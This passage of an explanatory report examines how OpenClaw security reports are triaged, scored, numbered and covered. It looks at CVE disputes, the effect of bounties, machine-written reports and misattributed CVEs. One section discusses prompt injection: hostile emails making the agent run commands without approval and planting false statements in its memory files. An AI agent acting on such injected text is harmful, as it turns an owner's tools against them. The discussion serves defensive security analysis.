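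There is no figure for how much the sandbox protects an ordinary owner who has also connected email, a calendar and a browser. Testers could send the same hostile emails to version 2.0 with the sandbox on and off, then count the successful attacks and the tasks the agent could no longer finish. The new setup check would be easier to evaluate because internet scanners can often infer an agent's version. They could compare how many installations from before and after 30 August let strangers in without a password.

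## How security reports are filed, checked and rewarded

Many of OpenClaw's flaws became public because outsiders reported them privately and the developers agreed that they were flaws. Other organisations then decided whether to give each flaw a CVE number and how severe to rate it, and editors decided whether to cover it for readers outside the field. Nearly all of these people and organisations stood to gain or lose from the decisions.

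### One flaw from report to score

OpenClaw's gateway limits how often a caller can guess its shared password. A researcher using the name KEXNA reported that a caller could get around this limit with a fake device token. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, records most of the steps that followed the report.

| Step | Who decides | What happened to this flaw |
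|---|---|---|
| Private report | The researcher, who also suggests a severity | KEXNA reported it, on a date the entry doesn't give |
| Triage | OpenClaw's developers | They accepted it as a flaw |
| Repair | OpenClaw's developers | Version 2026.3.31 fixed it |
| Advisory | OpenClaw's developers | The flaw became public on 31 March |
| CVE number | An organisation authorised to issue numbers | VulnCheck reserved one on 20 April and published it on 23 April |
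| Severity score | Usually whoever issues the number | VulnCheck gave two scores, 6.3 (medium) and 3.7 (low) |
| Known attacks | CISA | None as of 24 April |

The two scores differ because VulnCheck rated the same flaw with two versions of the CVSS formula, and version 4.0 produced the higher score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE entries, did not score the flaw.

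The entry also includes a forecast from September that put the chance of attackers using the flaw within 30 days at about 0.4%. The forecast is a better guide to urgency than either severity score, though it comes from a general statistical model rather than observations of OpenClaw installations.

Editors make the final decision about which flaws reach the news. A critical flaw makes a stronger headline than a medium-rated gap in a password limit, so the flaws reported there are not a representative sample of those researchers find.

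### VulnCheck and the missing CVE numbers

OpenClaw's developers can publish an advisory on GitHub without asking anyone, but a CVE number has to come from a numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE programme allows to issue these numbers. The authorities include GitHub, the security company JFrog, and VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

*OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes how VulnCheck tried to assign CVE identifiers to OpenClaw's advisories in bulk. OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, and 170 of them had no CVE. VulnCheck called "dibs" on them all, an informal signal to other numbering authorities that it meant to evaluate them. It had already written to two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied that GitHub's own identifiers were "fine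 at this stage, thanks".

MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme, turned the request down. It argued that a numbering authority can call dibs on a particular vulnerability but can't use the procedure to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that it had chosen the wrong format and then issued numbers one at a time. It numbered KEXNA's flaw in April and was still issuing numbers in June, when it published *CVE-2026-53838* (GCVE, 2026), a record of a race condition.

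The dispute matters because most of the tools that companies use to find vulnerable software search by CVE. In the 23 days between the repair and the assignment of a CVE number, a company relying on such a tool might not have known about KEXNA's flaw. GitHub's own alerts can miss flaws too, because they cover only advisories that GitHub has reviewed. Gooding cites a 2024 study from UC Irvine that found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories and fewer than six reviews a day, a backlog of about 95 years.

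Security professionals disagreed about whether this matters. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE was being pedantic, given that somebody had offered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at the Luxembourg response team CIRCL, asked why anyone needs a CVE when GitHub's advisories are public and documented. Dulaunoy has the better long-term argument, since a single list can fail or fall behind. Bressers largely agrees about the long term but points out that many organisations still ignore any flaw without a CVE.

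CVE counts can mislead people comparing products. OpenClaw's count depends partly on how much time VulnCheck's staff spent on it. Advisory counts can mislead too. The engineer Jerry Gamblin built a public tracker of OpenClaw's advisories. He later added the versions that fixed the flaws, because researchers had told him that readers could mistake the total for a count of unfixed ones.

### What OpenClaw requires of a reporter

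Under OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, a reporter should identify the exact lines of code, name the version tested and supply a demonstration that works on the latest release. The report must also show harm that crosses one of the project's documented trust boundaries, explain why none of the listed exclusions applies and suggest a fix. The developers may close a report as invalid if it lacks these elements.

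The requirement to suggest a fix is meant to filter out automated reports from people who don't understand what they are sending, and it probably does. It also discourages reports from owners who have watched an agent leak a file but can't read the code, and these owners may have seen something no scanner would find.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who found the open control panels and Moltbook's open database, is now responsible for security and trust at OpenClaw. The project publishes targets for answering reports on its security programme page.

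| Severity | First response | Target for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 hours | 7 days |
| High | 48 hours | 30 days |
| Medium | 5 days | 90 days |
| Low | 14 days | Best effort |

The developers have not published how often they meet these targets. They promise to credit researchers and not to sue anyone who acts in good faith.

The programme page also contains the sentence "Nothing is out of scope", while the security policy has a long list of exclusions. Both can hold if the sentence refers to parts of the project, such as the phone apps and ClawHub, and the exclusions refer to kinds of complaint. But the programme page lists prompt injection among the risks it covers, so a researcher who read only that page could spend a week on a report that the developers would close.

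### 1,309 reports by the end of April

OpenClaw received 1,309 reports from 10 January to 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day, according to Peter Steinberger's spring post. The columns for the remaining reports and the percentages below are calculated from his figures.

| | All reports | Marked critical | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as advisories | 535 | 14 | 521 |
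| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 | 651 |
| Neither | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Share published | 41% | 13% | 43% |

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. Chance can't explain the large gap between 13% and 43%, but it is less clear what the gap means.

The 13% may understate how often a report filed as critical described a real flaw, because the developers can change a report's severity during triage. If a researcher marks a real flaw critical and the developers publish it as high, it moves from the second column to the third, while reports that don't describe a real flaw stay in the critical column. The post doesn't include the number of ratings the developers changed.

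"Invalid" may also cover several kinds of report, and Steinberger gives only the total. Under the policy, the developers can close a report because it is false, lacks a demonstration, falls under an exclusion or repeats an earlier report. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, and there were probably many duplicates because hundreds of people were searching the same code.

A larger problem is that the developers judge complaints about their own product, using a trust model they wrote. Most software projects work this way, and nobody else knows the code as well. But GitHub keeps rejected reports private, so outsiders can't review the 746 themselves. If an independent reviewer overturned one closure in ten, the share of accepted reports would rise from 41% to about 47% overall, and from 13% to about 22% for critical ones. Critical reports would still be accepted less often than the rest, so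 Steinberger's general point would hold even if the developers had misjudged a moderate number of reports.

The closest thing to an outside check is the York University study of public complaints. Akhond and colleagues kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues that had a security label. Two reviewers judged each issue separately and agreed on 97% of those 180. Public issues differ from private reports, but the reviewers also set aside about half of the issues, even though their standard was looser than the developers'.

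The count of 535 published advisories is the most reliable figure in the table. Publishing an advisory takes work and embarrasses the project, so the developers had little reason to accept a report they didn't believe.

### Prompt injection and "dangerous" settings

OpenClaw's policy excludes attacks that rely only on prompt injection, but it accepts a report if the injected text gets past a login check, a tool restriction, an approval or a sandbox. A shorter, undated version that OpenClaw also used excludes "Prompt injection attacks" without qualification.

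This rule is reasonable because an advisory normally tells owners which version to install, and no version of OpenClaw makes its model immune to hostile text. If every email that fooled a model counted as a new vulnerability, the developers would publish many advisories that offered no fix, and owners would stop reading them. The rule also directs researchers to the controls outside the model, which the developers can fix. The advisory about changes to the agent's own settings, which OSV lists as high severity, came from a report about such a control.

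The argument against this rule is that a report's validity depends on which protections are turned on. By default, OpenClaw has its sandbox off and lets commands run without approval, so an injected command has few controls to get past. The same email could therefore produce a valid report against a locked-down installation and an invalid one against the installation most people have. As a result, the developers have to accept fewer reports if they turn on fewer protections by default.

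OpenClaw's security pages contradict each other about its defaults. The security programme page says that OpenClaw refuses commands missing from the allowlist and asks the owner first, while the current trust model describes the opposite behaviour as intentional. The programme page is undated and may describe an older version, but a researcher who relied on it would report expected behaviour as a flaw.

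The rule for memory files is harder to defend because it conflicts with another part of the same policy. The policy treats MEMORY.md and the daily logs as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them already has the owner's authority. For example, a report that a memory search returned hostile text from one of these files is invalid. But the developers also warn that the model "is not a trusted principal", and the model writes those files, sometimes after reading a stranger's email. The memory experiments showed how a false statement can get into them that way.

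Outside researchers would count more reports as security defects. Qi and colleagues regard narrow permissions and human approval for sensitive actions as "baseline requirements" for agents like OpenClaw. By that standard, the product is defective if an email can make an agent run a command without approval, even if the email doesn't bypass any safeguard. Akhond and colleagues similarly describe the reported problems as recurring failures at trust boundaries, not isolated bugs.

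The policy also rejects reports whose only finding is that an option with "dangerous" in its name weakens security. This is mostly reasonable, because some owners need an emergency override, and a report that it works as labelled adds no information. The exclusion is harder to justify when people turn on such an option without understanding it. Some did so after an error message showed them how to disable a connection check, though a clearer message would help those owners more than a CVE would.

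A broader exclusion covers any use that the documentation advises against. The developers write the documentation, so they could exclude a class of reports by adding a sentence. Nothing suggests that they have done this to dodge a particular report, but outsiders judging a rejection should check when the advice was added.

On balance, it makes sense to leave most prompt injection out of the advisories, as long as nobody uses them as a record of how safe the agent is. A separate public list of successful injections that records the model, the settings and what the agent did would give owners the missing information without asking the developers for a patch they can't write.

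### Who gains from a report

Publishing a flaw can help a researcher get a job or a client, and a severe flaw in a famous program helps more than a minor one in an obscure program. Steinberger would prefer a system that gave people more credit for finding and fixing a flaw than for filing "the scariest GHSA title", meaning the most alarming advisory. Severity ratings from people seeking credit therefore deserve some suspicion, but a researcher's ambition doesn't make a working demonstration less convincing.

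VulnCheck told the CVE programme that it wanted CVE numbers for OpenClaw's flaws "in response to client interest". That is a legitimate reason, and the numbers are also useful to people who aren't its customers, but it means that security companies' attention goes to the software their customers ask about.

Developers, by contrast, have a reason to keep the number of advisories low, because competitors and reporters will quote the total. They can reduce it by rejecting doubtful reports, but they also benefit from fixing flaws quickly and publicly, as the title of Steinberger's post suggests. News sites want a clear and surprising story, which a large total provides. Explaining which settings an attack requires makes the story longer and less surprising.

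### curl's bounty and machine-written reports

Some projects pay for reports, which adds another incentive. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bounty programme until the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that curl's developers closed the programme because false and AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. They still accept reports through GitHub but don't pay for them.

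Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, he added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public helped only a little. He blames people more than the technology, since AI has made reports easy to send and marketers tell people that sending them works.

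OpenClaw's experience suggests that eliminating bounties doesn't solve the problem. Its security policy offers none, although the programme page allows for occasional payments for serious flaws. Reports still arrived at about 12 a day, apparently because fame was enough of an incentive. Steinberger writes that the number has since dropped significantly and credits the work on securing the program, but he gives no later figures. Stricter requirements may also have discouraged people.

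Some machine-written reports are useful. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites Stenberg's estimate that more than a hundred good reports prepared with AI had led to corrections. AISLE's automated search found real flaws in OpenClaw. One open-source maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". If that is typical, many of OpenClaw's rejected reports may describe real behaviour that the developers don't consider a flaw, and the word "nonsense" understates the importance of the argument about scope.

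That quotation comes from a page advertising Patch the Planet, the programme with OpenAI, so Trail of Bits had reason to choose maintainers who complained about everyone else's reports. By the programme's own count, its engineers had found 2,055 issues across 72 projects and written repairs for 679, and the projects had accepted 472. When software can find bugs this quickly, the limit is how many people can check and repair them. A triage rule that saves developers' time therefore has some value even when it wrongly rejects a few reports.

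### Two CVEs that belong to other tools

A security report can pass every check and still be attributed to the wrong product. Qi and colleagues wrote in their survey of agent security that researchers had disclosed two critical CVEs in OpenClaw by January 2026, but the official records assign both to other software.

| Number | In the survey | In the official record | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
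| CVE-2025-49596 | OpenClaw: access to the gateway without a login, score 9.4 | MCP Inspector before version 0.14.1: missing login check between two parts of the tool, score 9.4 | 13 June 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6514 | OpenClaw: command injection, score 9.6 | mcp-remote, versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15: command injection when connecting to an untrusted server, score 9.6 | 9 July 2025 |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting language models to other programs. NVD's record, *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), covers MCP Inspector, which developers use to test MCP connections. MITRE's record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), covers mcp-remote, which links a local program to an MCP server elsewhere.

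The survey's account cannot be right, because Steinberger released the first version of what became OpenClaw on 24 November 2025, more than five months after the first CVE appeared and more than four months after the second. An owner might separately have installed an old copy of either tool, but the flaw would still be in that tool, not in OpenClaw.

The scores in the survey are correct, so somebody had seen accurate information about these flaws before the product name changed. The survey's nearest citation is to a Noma Security blog post about Clawdbot, but it follows the next sentence, which is about exposed gateways. The mistake could have begun in the blog post or in the survey. The journal accepted the survey in April, after about two months, without catching the error in review.

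Tenable lists different numbers for the OpenClaw flaws from that period: CVE-2026-25253, which let a browser attack expose the gateway's token, and CVE-2026-24763 and CVE-2026-25157, which are both command injection flaws. The survey's broader argument about agents doesn't depend on the two wrong numbers, but a reader using them to confirm that an agent was safe would have looked for OpenClaw updates that never existed.

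SecureMolt, a website for OpenClaw users, made a similar mistake. Its page *CVE-2025-59466 & CVE-2026-21636* presents two flaws as OpenClaw's own and describes the first as a way around the gateway's login. OpenClaw's security policy mentions the same two numbers as flaws in Node.js, the software OpenClaw runs on, and describes the first as a way to make a program stop responding. Whoever wrote the page probably saw the numbers in OpenClaw's policy and guessed what the flaws were.

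Anyone can catch errors like these by looking up the number and reading which product the record names. Summaries published under a respected name need the same check. The Cloud Security Alliance labels some of its notes on agent security as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed, but readers may not learn this when another writer cites the notes simply as the Alliance's findings. The notes can help a reader find the original advisory, but they shouldn't replace it.

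### Seven questions for readers

A reader without technical training can learn a lot about a security claim by asking seven questions:

- Which version did the flaw affect? An old flaw may no longer matter to an owner who updates.
- Which settings did the attack need? A flaw in an optional feature threatens only the people who use it.
- What access did the attacker need at the start? An attack that begins with the owner's password is less alarming than one that begins with an email.
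- Has anyone else reproduced it, or could they?
- Has anyone repaired it, and can outsiders see the repair?
- Who did the counting, and what did they count?
- Who gains if readers believe the claim?

The table shows how they apply to a vendor's report (AISLE's post about its OpenClaw findings) and a developer's statement (Steinberger's post about the 1,309 reports).

| Question | AISLE's report, by Fort | Steinberger's statement, from OpenClaw |
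|---|---|---|
| Version | Names none, but gives advisory numbers that lead to the versions | Gives a closing date for the totals but no versions for the repairs |
| Settings | The critical flaw needs the add-on for phone calls, and others need particular channels | Says little about the default settings |
| Access needed | An anonymous phone call, for the critical flaw | Mocks reports that begin with a stolen token, without linking to any |
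| Reproduction | Possible, because the old code is public | Impossible for the rejected reports, which are private |
| Repair | Complete for all 15 flaws | Names types of repaired flaws but not the advisories |
| Who counted | AISLE, from public credits that anyone can recount | GitHub added up the totals, but the developers decided what was invalid |
| Who gains | AISLE, which sells the system that found the flaws | OpenClaw and the companies that support it |

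AISLE's individual findings are well supported, but the background claims in the same post are not. Fort gives no source for his claims that millions of people run OpenClaw and that 93% of more than 42,000 exposed instances were vulnerable "through default configurations". The second claim is also hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's ordinary default, which accepts connections only from the owner's machine.

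Steinberger's statement is credible evidence that the developers received far more reports than they could comfortably handle and that many of the critical ratings were exaggerated. Other maintainers describe the same problems. The statement is weak evidence that 87% of the critical reports were worthless, because only the developers have seen those reports. If they published even a random sample of 50 closed reports, with passwords and names removed, outsiders could test that figure.
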